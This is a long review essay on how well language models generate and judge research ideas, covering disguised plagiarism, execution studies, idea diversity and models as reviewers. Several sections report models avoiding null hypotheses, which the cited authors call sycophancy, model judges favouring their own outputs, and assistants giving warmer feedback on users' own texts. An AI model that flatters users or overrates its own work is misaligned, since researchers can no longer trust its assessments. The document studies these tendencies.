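Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were copied and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals from Si's generator running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four were proposals that Si's team had published as examples, and ten were papers by an automated system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored similarity from 1 (original) to 5 (every step of the method matches existing work). A 4 meant that the document took much of its method from two or three papers without credit.

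The experts gave 18 documents (36%) a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose papers were the suspected sources, and they confirmed such a score for 12 documents (24%). Telling experts to presume copying may have inflated their scores, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more. The study shows that documents can pass as novel when nobody is looking for a source, but it included no proposals written by people, so it does not show that models copy more than scientists do. One of the published examples proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating a model's uncertainty. An existing paper had described the same thing as a weighted adjacency matrix, and its authors confirmed the match, which the reviewers in Si's earlier study had missed.

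Changing the vocabulary used to describe a method can hide the fact that the idea is old. A method consists of relations between steps, such as measuring how similar several answers are and inferring uncertainty from the pattern. Those relations stay the same when a writer renames the parts, gives a new motivation and changes the order. An expert who recognises the relations will see that the idea is the same, but a search for the new terms may miss the old paper.

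Automatic checks had this difficulty. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o received a proposal together with its source, they recognised the copy about 89% of the time. When they had to search for the source themselves, they caught 51% and 69% of the copies. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it received.

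Newer checks catch more copies, but some do so by rejecting nearly everything. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring around a different theory. They ran each check twice, once with the original paper among the earlier work and once without it. They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas that seemed new compared with earlier papers but were partly realised in later ones. The table shows four of the checks, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the final decision.

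| Check | Copies rejected, source present (of 380) | Copies rejected, source removed (of 380) | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si's generator | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from Si's generator rejected almost as many proposals when the source paper was absent as when it was present, so its perfect record on copies shows little about whether it can detect them. ClaimNov, which the researchers designed themselves, breaks a proposal into separate claims and compares each with earlier claims. The last two checks got their good results on an easy search, because each disguised proposal came with at most 20 earlier papers. Finding the right paper in the whole literature was the main obstacle in Gupta and Pruthi's tests. A model also labeled which of the 400 ideas were new,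 so some apparent false alarms may have been correct.

Another way to test a novelty score is to check whether scientists later pursue the idea. In *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), ideas that a model judge rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but a truly unusual idea is also less likely to appear in other people's papers soon afterwards. Ideas score higher on this test when they anticipate where the field is going, so an assistant that questioned the field's assumptions would score lower.

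### Carrying out the ideas

The most demanding test of an idea is to carry out the research. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used ideas from the team's earlier study, in which reviewers had rated AI ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models, on seven topics such as bias, safety and mathematics. The AI ideas came from a generator based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

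The team recruited 66 researchers to carry out the ideas, and 43 finished. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. Nineteen projects used human ideas and 24 used AI ideas. The participants had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

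| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas had scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more, by an extra 1.0 points for novelty, 1.8 for excitement, 1.8 for effectiveness and 1.3 overall. The AI ideas ended up below the human ideas on every measure, but these final differences were not significant when the analysis used one average score per project. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they were worse.

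Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards, they could see its results and noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak experimental designs. Differences in how people carried out the ideas seem to explain little. Participants made about three changes per project in both groups, and reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and equally faithful to the original ideas. For six AI ideas that called for human evaluators, participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money, but excluding these ideas did not change the conclusions.

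The fall in novelty scores is surprising, because failure doesn't make a method less new. Perhaps reviewers recognised old methods more easily once they saw them in full, or perhaps disappointing results lowered their opinion of the whole project. The second explanation would fit Liu and Zhai's finding that reviewers' novelty scores are hard to separate from quality.

Testing ideas by executing them also has weaknesses. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that execution is costly and that the result depends on the implementer's skill as well as the idea's quality. Random assignment balances skill only on average, and with 43 projects in the execution study, some imbalance is likely. For example, people assigned AI ideas spent 19 fewer hours on them, though they knew their topics slightly better. The study's ideas were also all about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the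 results are weak evidence of how good current models' ideas are. They are stronger evidence about the validity of rating ideas before execution, because those ratings correlated only weakly with the ratings after execution in most cases.

A varied set of ideas is useful mainly because it raises the chance that some of them are worth pursuing. Suppose one assistant proposes 50 distinct ideas, of which 2% are sound, and another proposes 20, of which 25% are sound. The first set is more diverse, but it contains one sound idea and the second contains five. A better measure would therefore count distinct ideas that are also sound. A sound idea need not produce a positive result. For example, a study of whether an honesty questionnaire measures honesty would be useful whatever it found. However, ratings of ideas on paper are a poor guide to soundness, and testing 43 ideas by experiment took Si's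 participants about 4,400 hours.

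## Comparisons of research ideas from models and from scientists

Most comparisons of model and human research ideas don't carry the ideas out. The best known is *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, which Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto published in 2024. Of the more than 100 natural language processing researchers who took part, some wrote ideas and others rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The raters found the model's ideas more novel, but the model mostly repeated itself, and they saw only a small selection of its ideas.

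*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single model gave similar answers to open-ended requests from run to run, and that different models often gave similar answers to one another. The requests were general rather than research questions. Three large studies from 2026 looked at research ideas, and they seem to disagree about whether models' ideas are less diverse than scientists' ideas.

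### The kinds of idea that models favour

Chen and colleagues used their categories to compare models' research ideas with those of scientists who had built on the same earlier work. They took 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea, rewrote it as a motivation and a method, and picked out four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works, and each proposed an idea.

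| | Scientists | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas whose motivation is to connect separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas whose main method is to combine or unify approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalized entropy over seven kinds of motivation | 0.93 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Normalized entropy over seven kinds of method | 0.92 | 0.72–0.88 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the scientists' mix of motivations, but 35% of its ideas would still need a different kind of motivation to match it.

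The researchers also reduced each idea from the scientists and two of the models to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The main verb was "integrate" in 34% of the models' ideas and 2% of the scientists', and "replace" in 1% of the models' ideas and 9% of the scientists'. This matters for framing because a scientist who proposes replacing part of a method has usually decided that something about it is wrong, whereas a proposal to integrate two methods can accept the assumptions behind both.

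Poor writing does not explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than the scientists at naming a specific obstacle and avoiding boilerplate, but its distribution of motivations was about as far from theirs as Gemini's was.

The task may encourage models to connect existing work, because it gives them a handful of papers and asks for gaps across them. The scientists did not start from these sets of papers, which the researchers reconstructed from the finished papers. Rewording the prompt made little difference, nor did replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers. But both checks still used a small set of papers, so models might connect work less often when they start from an odd result or a failed experiment.

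### Hypotheses that predict no effect

An assistant can also challenge the person directing it by proposing that an expected effect does not exist. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, often before journal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each paper's hypotheses, the question they addressed and some background. The researchers discarded material that gave the hypotheses away, then gave 26 models only the question and background and asked them to propose as many hypotheses as the paper had.

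One question was how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their hostility towards the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because the hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o's hypothesis was that more content from the other side would reduce hostility, and OpenAI's o3's was that the effect would depend on how partisan the user was. Both models' hypotheses presupposed that there was an effect.

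Scientists rarely predict that there will be no effect. They did so in 0.8% of the papers, and every model did so significantly less often. In a sample of 10,000 papers, scientists predicted no effect in 103, while the models tested on that sample each did so in between 1 and 33. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists predicted no effect, none of the models did. Giving the models access to the web or to the paper's introduction did not close the gap. The relative difference is large, but scientists make such predictions in only about one paper in a hundred.

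Bao and colleagues describe this as a kind of sycophancy, though their evidence about the cause is mixed. If training on human preferences discouraged predictions of no effect, base models should make more of them. In two of three model families the base version did make far more, but in the third it made slightly fewer. Publication bias is another possible cause, because models learn from a literature that leaves out many null results. The team also prompted the models for "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses, which may have contributed because null results are hard to publish. Their checks varied the papers and the background text, which does not isolate the effect of the word "publishable". The scientists who wrote the papers also knew their own results, so some may have adopted the prediction after finding no effect.

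### Ideas that scientists went on to pursue

The two comparisons so far worked backwards from finished papers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether models would propose what scientists did next. Agents running on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

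A language model divided every proposal and paper into five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a second model checked whether any of the most similar proposals shared each part, and rare matches counted for more. The 2026 papers covered 11–14% of one another's ideas, depending on the area. The models' proposals covered roughly 2% of the papers' ideas, about 18% of the human level. They came closer to the human level in the literature they cited, at 26%.

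The table shows how often 2026 papers on machine learning systems had a match among other papers from that year, and among proposals from two models whose agents each had an assigned topic.

| Part of the idea | Other 2026 papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

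Zhong and colleagues conclude that choosing a method limits models more than choosing a problem does. One example consistent with this involves language models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which ones to use. Loading experts that are not already in fast memory takes time. A 2026 paper retrained the router to favour recently used experts. One proposal by Qwen3.8-27B left the network unchanged and added a system that predicted which experts a prompt would need. Another of its proposals, however, did retrain the router.

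The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash support the conclusion less well. Its proposals matched human problems only about 6% as often as other papers did, so they already differed from scientists' work in the choice of problem. The overlap was greater under broader labels. In automated research, when the model's agents had assigned topics and could read one another's earlier proposals, they took up most of the tasks and most of the methods that scientists used, but only about half of the combinations of task and method. The model's proposals therefore covered much the same topics as scientists' work but usually addressed different questions.

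When the team enlarged some sets of 300 proposals up to 17-fold, to equal the number of human papers, matching still levelled off well below the human level. Exposure to the 2026 papers during training apparently did not help either, since the two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer ones.

Part of the human lead probably comes from newer information. Scientists in the field writing in August 2026 could respond to the same papers and software released that spring, which would make their papers more alike. The agents knew only the literature up to 2025, apart from whatever the newer models had learned in training.

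### Why the studies seem to disagree about diversity

Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from seven reasoning models did not differ significantly in variety from the authors' own, while those from nineteen models without reasoning were less varied. Chen's team found that all nine of its models produced a narrower range of ideas than scientists did, and Zhong's team found that no set of proposals was as diverse as the human papers. However, the studies measured different things.

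| | Chen and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Four to eight earlier papers | A searchable literature, sometimes with a topic | A question and background from one paper |
| What the model writes | A motivation and a method | A full proposal with citations | One or more hypotheses |
| Measure of diversity | Spread over categories of idea | Share of each proposal that similar proposals do not repeat | Spread of embeddings |

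In Bao's study, the models answered questions that scientists had already chosen, while in the other two studies they also had to decide what was worth asking. Zhong's results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. When agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose their own direction, their idea diversity was 13–19%, compared with 84–88% for human papers. Agents running on K2 Horizon scored 38–66% without an assigned topic and 77–83% with one. These comparisons favor the models, because each set of 300 proposals was compared with a human set 4 to 17 times as large, in which near-duplicates are more likely. Even with this advantage, much of the variety in the agents' ideas came from the topics they received. A laboratory that gives a thousand agents one broad question is unlikely to get the variety that Bao's team found across thousands of different questions.

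Bao's measure of variety also doesn't account for the type of idea. The team took the position of each hypothesis in embedding space relative to its question, reduced these positions to two or three dimensions, and measured how widely they spread across many papers. If a model answered a hundred questions by proposing to integrate two methods, with different methods each time, the embeddings could spread widely even though all hundred ideas would fall into the same one of Chen's categories. This can happen, as the reasoning models had the more varied embeddings but were among the least likely to predict no effect. OpenAI's o1 did so in one of 10,000 papers.

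The two teams' findings are compatible for models without reasoning. Bao's team found that these models' hypotheses about the same paper resembled one another more than any other group's did. Chen's team compared ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had developed from the same earlier papers. The two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.72 and 0.78 between each model's ideas and the scientists'. Using models from several developers may not make the ideas much more varied, since Bao's team found that hypotheses from the same developer's models were no more alike than those from different developers' models.

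The studies still conflict on the effect of reasoning. Bao's team compared reasoning models with other models that also differed in size, age and training. Chen's team switched reasoning on and off within the same model, which isolates the effect of reasoning better, but they tested only two models. With reasoning on, the share of ideas that connected separate work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Reasoning may help a model find different answers to a given question while making its choice of question more uniform. Sorting Bao's hypotheses into Chen's categories would help test this.

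None of the three studies included ideas from the strongest models of late 2026. Bao's models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and Zhong's are mainly small or inexpensive ones. The studies also never had people with opposing views direct the models, so their results on diversity are evidence about homogenization but don't show whether an assistant amplifies a particular director's framing.

### How scientists and models choose among ideas

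Varied ideas do little for a field if researchers pursue only the familiar ones. Bao and colleagues sent scientists five model-generated hypotheses each, based on the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. The analysis uses 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Authors preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. When an author rated two hypotheses equally on the other three scales, they were about 0.26 points more willing to pursue one that was 0.2 closer to their own in cosine similarity. Authors also rated similar hypotheses as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. An extra point for probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for novelty. A director who picks from a model's suggestions in this way will tend to end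 up near their starting view, even if the model has no bias towards it.

The study did not include human suggestions for comparison, though, so it cannot show that AI makes this worse. Scientists may be just as fond of colleagues' ideas that resemble their own. The participants also knew that a model had written the hypotheses. Senior scientists rated the hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability but were less willing to pursue them, which suggests that the source affected some answers.

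Automatic measures of novelty agreed poorly with authors' own ratings. The team tested them on 5,000 pairs of hypotheses that the same author had rated differently for novelty. Embedding distance, unusual word combinations and several trained scoring models all picked the hypothesis the author had rated higher about as often as chance. This may partly reflect different definitions of novelty, because several of the measures compare a hypothesis only with the question and background, while authors know the wider literature. A model that the team trained on scientists' ratings chose correctly in about 63% of pairs, and a version trained only on biology did so in 69% of biology pairs. Conference reviewers agreed with one another on 61% of pairs, but this figure is not directly comparable because they were judging whole papers.

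General-purpose model judges tended to score nearly everything fairly high, and encouraging them to use the extremes barely widened the range. They rated hypotheses from models as more novel than human hypotheses (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1, and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). The researchers treat this as a bias, but no scientist in the survey rated the human hypotheses for comparison. Experts in Si's 2024 study also found model ideas more novel, so the judges may be partly right.

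Bao and colleagues suggest that scientists' preference for the familiar could narrow a field even when models offer varied ideas. They looked for signs of this in 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that stated no null result or null expectation had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It then rose sharply, especially in medicine, where AI is more common as a method or topic. Each field's average position in embedding space also moved faster after 2022. In medicine, the spread of papers around that average widened briefly and then shrank.

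AI is only one possible explanation for the drop in null statements. The researchers could not tell which authors had used language models, and a null statement in an abstract may report a result rather than a hypothesis. Research may also have shifted towards large datasets, which produce fewer non-significant results. In medicine, the decline of pandemic research over the same years could have changed the mix of topics. The researchers did rule out AI polishing as the cause, because the rate of null statements stayed the same when they had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019.

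The researchers also simulated a field in which AI produces more studies but makes their errors more alike. At full automation, the field's net knowledge was 0.76 out of a maximum of 1 when all null results were visible, and 0.56 when most were not. This difference does not estimate how much harm AI would add, because it includes the loss of null results that human publishing already causes and because the researchers chose the parameters for illustration.

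### Whether published papers are a fair baseline

In all three studies, the human ideas had already been filtered, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Scientists drop ideas that look weak, revise others when experiments fail, and submit the rest to reviewers, who reject some. The human ideas in Chen's study came from selective conferences and a selective journal, so some of the difference could reflect what reviewers accept rather than what scientists think of.

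Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of scientists' first ideas connect separate work, and that such ideas are a third as likely as others to be published. They would then make up 12.5% of published papers, close to the 12.1% that Chen and colleagues found. For selection to explain the whole gap, scientists' first ideas would have to connect separate work as often as the models' ideas do. If they matched the model with the smallest share of connecting ideas, 47.1%, other ideas would have to be about 6.5 times as likely to be published. If they matched the model at 64.2%, other ideas would have to be 13 times as likely. Selection that strong seems unlikely, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

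Selection works in the opposite direction for predictions of no effect, because scientists often leave null results unpublished. The 0.8% in Bao's preprints may therefore understate how often they make such predictions. Some scientists also had help from language models with recent papers, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge. That would tend to make the human papers look more like the models' ideas and hide some of the difference.

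A fairer comparison would give scientists the same earlier papers as the models and record their first ideas before any experiments. Si's 2024 study came closest, since its experts wrote new ideas for the study, but it covered only one field. The best baseline also depends on how the ideas will be used. Colleagues' first ideas are the right comparison for a director who asks an assistant for twenty ideas to discuss, but published papers are better for a laboratory that plans to let agents carry out whatever they propose.

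### Whether matching later papers rewards conformity

Like the *HindSight* test, *IdeaTaste* favours proposals that follow a field's direction over those that question it. Zhong and colleagues say that they use their measure to describe scientists' choices and do not assume that those choices were good. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest expert ratings, perhaps because vague proposals are easier to match. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was among the models that matched the fewest, received the highest ratings.

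To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, the team asked eleven experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026, without telling them the source of each. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. The table shows average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success |
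|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Papers without one | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 |
| Proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 |
| Proposals without one | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker research directions. The scores for expected success support this, but the overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals were almost the same, and there were only 48 of each. Among the human papers, by contrast, reviewers thought the unmatched ones slightly more likely to succeed. The human papers also had an advantage over the proposals in expected success, because researchers had already carried out the work and chosen to release it. Reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so a low opinion of AI could have affected their ratings.

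The reviewers' average scores are also weak evidence about the rare proposal that breaks with a field's framing. Experts judge a proposal's chance of success partly by the assumptions they share with their colleagues. In the 1960s, most gastroenterologists would probably have given a low score to the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

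## Models as reviewers and judges of research

An automated laboratory that produces thousands of proposals has to discard most of them, and a model judge is much cheaper than a panel of experts. Even a slight bias in the judge can remove variety. Suppose 10% of the laboratory's ideas are unconventional, and in each round the judge keeps 50% of the conventional ideas and 40% of the unconventional ones. After five rounds, only 3.5% of the surviving ideas are unconventional. Human reviewers have biases too, but an idea that one reviewer dislikes can go to another with different tastes. Kohli found that model judges' errors are strongly correlated, so sending the idea to another model gives less protection.

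A lenient judge passes weak work, so it leaves the director's framing unchallenged. A judge with self-preference overrates text from itself or similar models, and a conservative judge scores unfamiliar work below familiar work of equal quality. Both biases tend to homogenize research. A judge may also respond to who wrote a proposal or what verdict the user hopes for, which is the most direct way it can amplify the director's framing.

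### Leniency

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones, using 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Experts judged the soundness of some of them from the proposal alone. The table compares the experts' labels with the judgments of LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, under a standard prompt and a more aggressive one. The last two rows follow from the model's reported scores, which imply that the experts considered about 26% of the proposals sound.

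| | Standard prompt | Aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Sound proposals accepted | 100% | 74.4% |
| All proposals accepted | about 96% | about 52% |
| Share of accepted proposals that were sound | about 27% | about 37% |

With the standard prompt, the model filtered out almost nothing. The aggressive prompt made it more useful, but the model then also rejected a quarter of the sound proposals. Results from one older model are weak evidence about current ones, but the newer models that Bao's and Miao's teams used as judges were also lenient.

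Leniency is harmless when a laboratory only wants a ranking, because adding two points to every score leaves the order unchanged. It matters when the judge must decide whether work is good enough to rely on, as in a safety assessment. Asking the judge to be stricter only partly solves the problem, because a judge can also err by rejecting nearly everything, as the novelty check from Si's generator did.

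### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition. Self-preference means that a model favours its own text over text from people or other models, and self-recognition means that it can tell its own text apart from other text. A model can prefer its own text without recognising it, for example because it gives high ratings to the style it writes in. Removing the author's name therefore does not prevent self-preference.

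A model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) accounts for this by using tasks where one answer can be objectively better than another. Suppose a judge and a rival model answer 100 questions. Only the judge is right on 25, only the rival is right on 5, and their answers are equally good on the other 70. If the judge prefers its own answer on all 25 questions that only it got right, and on 4 of the 5 that only the rival got right, most of its self-preference is legitimate. But it has still kept 80% of the errors that the rival's answers could have corrected.

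The study found much the same pattern. Models that were better at a task were also better judges of it, and much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. But when stronger models made a mistake, they favoured their own answer more than weaker models did. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this harmful kind of self-preference.

Research proposals have no answer key, so an experimenter has to control for quality another way. One option is to have two models judge their own and each other's proposals. The scores below are invented.

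| | Proposals by model A | Proposals by model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 7.0 | 6.6 | 0.4 |

Both judges rate A's proposals higher, but the gap is 0.6 points larger when A is the judge. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels out any difference in quality that both judges detect, along with either judge's general leniency. The remaining 0.6 points suggest self-preference, though we can't tell which judge is biased. A taste that the two models share would also cancel out, so the experimenter needs scores from people too. The possibility of a shared taste limits what we can conclude from Bao's finding that model judges rated models' hypotheses as more novel than scientists' own.

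Evidence from tasks with clear answers gives a reason to expect that models will also favor their own work when they review research, though it doesn't measure whether they do. A model that designs an honesty study around a poor questionnaire may well approve the questionnaire when it reviews the study, because the mistaken belief that led it to choose the questionnaire would also affect its review.

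### Authors' names and users' hopes

An experimenter can test whether a judge responds to an author's identity by submitting the same manuscript under different names. A well-known name is some evidence that an unseen experiment was done carefully, but it doesn't make a visible flaw in the argument less serious. The same method can test whether a judge responds to the user's hopes, by presenting a proposal as the user's favourite in one prompt and as a stranger's in another. Sharma's team found evidence of such an effect when assistants gave warmer feedback on users' own texts, but those assistants were from 2023.

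A laboratory can fairly easily hide names and wishes from the judge, but the director's interests are harder to hide because a judge usually needs to know what question a proposal is supposed to answer.

### Novelty and conservatism

Models reviewing papers seldom raise novelty unprompted. *Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin et al., 2025) compared the aspects of a paper that eight models and human experts focused on in their reviews. The models raised novelty in 0.6% to 10.6% of the cases where the experts did, with OpenAI's o1 the highest, and raised validity in at least 98.5% of the cases where the experts did. About 91% of the models' comments on validity had a counterpart in the experts' reviews, but a reviewer who questioned the validity of every paper would probably do about as well.

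All eight models are now old, and a prompt that mentions novelty might fix the omission, but the verdict may then depend on the prompt's wording. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts on the same question.

A judge that ignores novelty will miss copied ideas, but has no particular reason to reject original ones. In *HindSight*, Jiang concluded that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, which is, if anything, some evidence against conservatism. *TastyBench* (2025) found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations. They may therefore fail to recognise promising work, but the researchers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of a paper's promise.

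A direct test would need unconventional claims whose outcomes are known. The bacterial theory of ulcers would be a poor choice because every current model's training data includes its confirmation. An experimenter could collect unconventional claims made after a model's training data ends, including some that later evidence confirmed and some that it refuted. Each would be paired with a conventional claim that had equally good support at the time. A conservative judge would rate the unconventional claims lower than their pairs in both groups. The test should include refuted claims because most unconventional claims are wrong, and a good judge should often doubt them.

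The evidence that model judges are conservative is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are lenient. Conservatism is plausible because preference training rewards typical text, but a preference for typical wording need not extend to typical ideas.

### Human reviewers and conference trials

Human review is an inconsistent standard to compare models with. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two independent committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

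Studies also disagree about whether human reviewers are conservative. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 researchers score 15 medical grant proposals and found that highly novel ones received lower scores. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, found that manuscripts with unusual combinations of references were more likely to be accepted at 49 journals. Grant reviewers judge a plan and journal reviewers judge finished results, which may explain part of the difference. If so, reviewers are more likely to mark down unconventional work when they judge it as a plan, which is the form an automated laboratory has to screen.

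Conferences have so far used AI mostly to support reviewers. In a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, an AI system commented on vague or mistaken remarks, and 27% of the reviewers who received its comments revised their reviews. AAAI, another large AI conference, planned to supplement human reviews with AI-written ones at its 2026 meeting, without scores or recommendations. Neither arrangement lets a model reject papers, so neither can show what would happen to unconventional work if models had that power.

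### The TASTE benchmark

The most relevant test for alignment research has models choose between research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built this test from 93 proposals that staff at Anthropic and other organisations had written for a research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have motivated these proposals. After some editing, the team kept 45 questions, and Opus 4.6 wrote three new proposals for each. A typical question was what research would help when a system does well on tests of resistance to attack but fails against new attacks once it is in use.

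Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. Four researchers scored each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers outside that person's discussion pair shared the preference 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise the figure, which was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for revised judgments in which the researcher had strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and used each proposal in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

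Estimated human performance on these pairs is 77%. Many pairs combine proposals for different questions, and no other researcher had scored both proposals. The team therefore drew a score for each proposal from researchers outside the discussion pair and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, agreeing with the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs. The others scored between about 41% and the high fifties, which is compatible with guessing. Fable 5's agreement rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time.

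### Rewarding an answer to the question

Fable 5 did worse on pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, compared with 60% overall. If both figures come from the same setup, it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, well below chance.

Both researchers and models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway. Their written justifications relied on the question in 42% of cases when the two proposals shared one and in 5% when they did not. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

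This result is small but closely relevant to framing. If a proposal's point is that the director has asked the wrong question, it will look like a poor answer to that question. A judge that rewards fit to the question would tend to discard such proposals, even without being told which conclusion the director prefers. Hiding the question during part of the review is an easy precaution, but it also removes information the judge may need to decide whether the work is useful.

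Showing models examples of the researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' justifications suggest that they often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. Someone directing research who trains a judge on their own past decisions might likewise get their own preferences back and mistake them for an independent judgment.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the team averaged over both orders. A laboratory that used only one order would get a less reliable answer than the benchmark scores suggest.

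### What 92 pairs can show

With 92 pairs, a score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 scored 60%, which is roughly nine more correct pairs than guessing would give. If 19 models guessed independently at random, the best would have a roughly even chance of reaching 60%. Fable 5's gains from extra reasoning make pure luck less likely, although they were measured on the same pairs. The comparison with human researchers is more reliable because the gap is 17 points, but some proposals appear in up to ten pairs, so the real uncertainty is larger than the simple calculation implies. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

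Baig and colleagues point out that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance although they were among the strongest on general tests of agents. This is evidence that this kind of judgment does not improve automatically as models become more capable. A ten-point difference between two models could easily be luck, so the result does not establish that the newer models are worse than Fable 5.

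The test may also have been unusually hard for models because of how the team made the proposals. Opus 4.6 wrote all of them and, acting as a grader, screened them in several rounds before the researchers saw any. This screening probably removed the proposals with faults that the model could detect. The pairs may therefore test mainly the differences that models overlook, and models might do better on an unscreened set. Because the same model wrote every proposal, the test also doesn't measure whether judges prefer models' proposals to people's.

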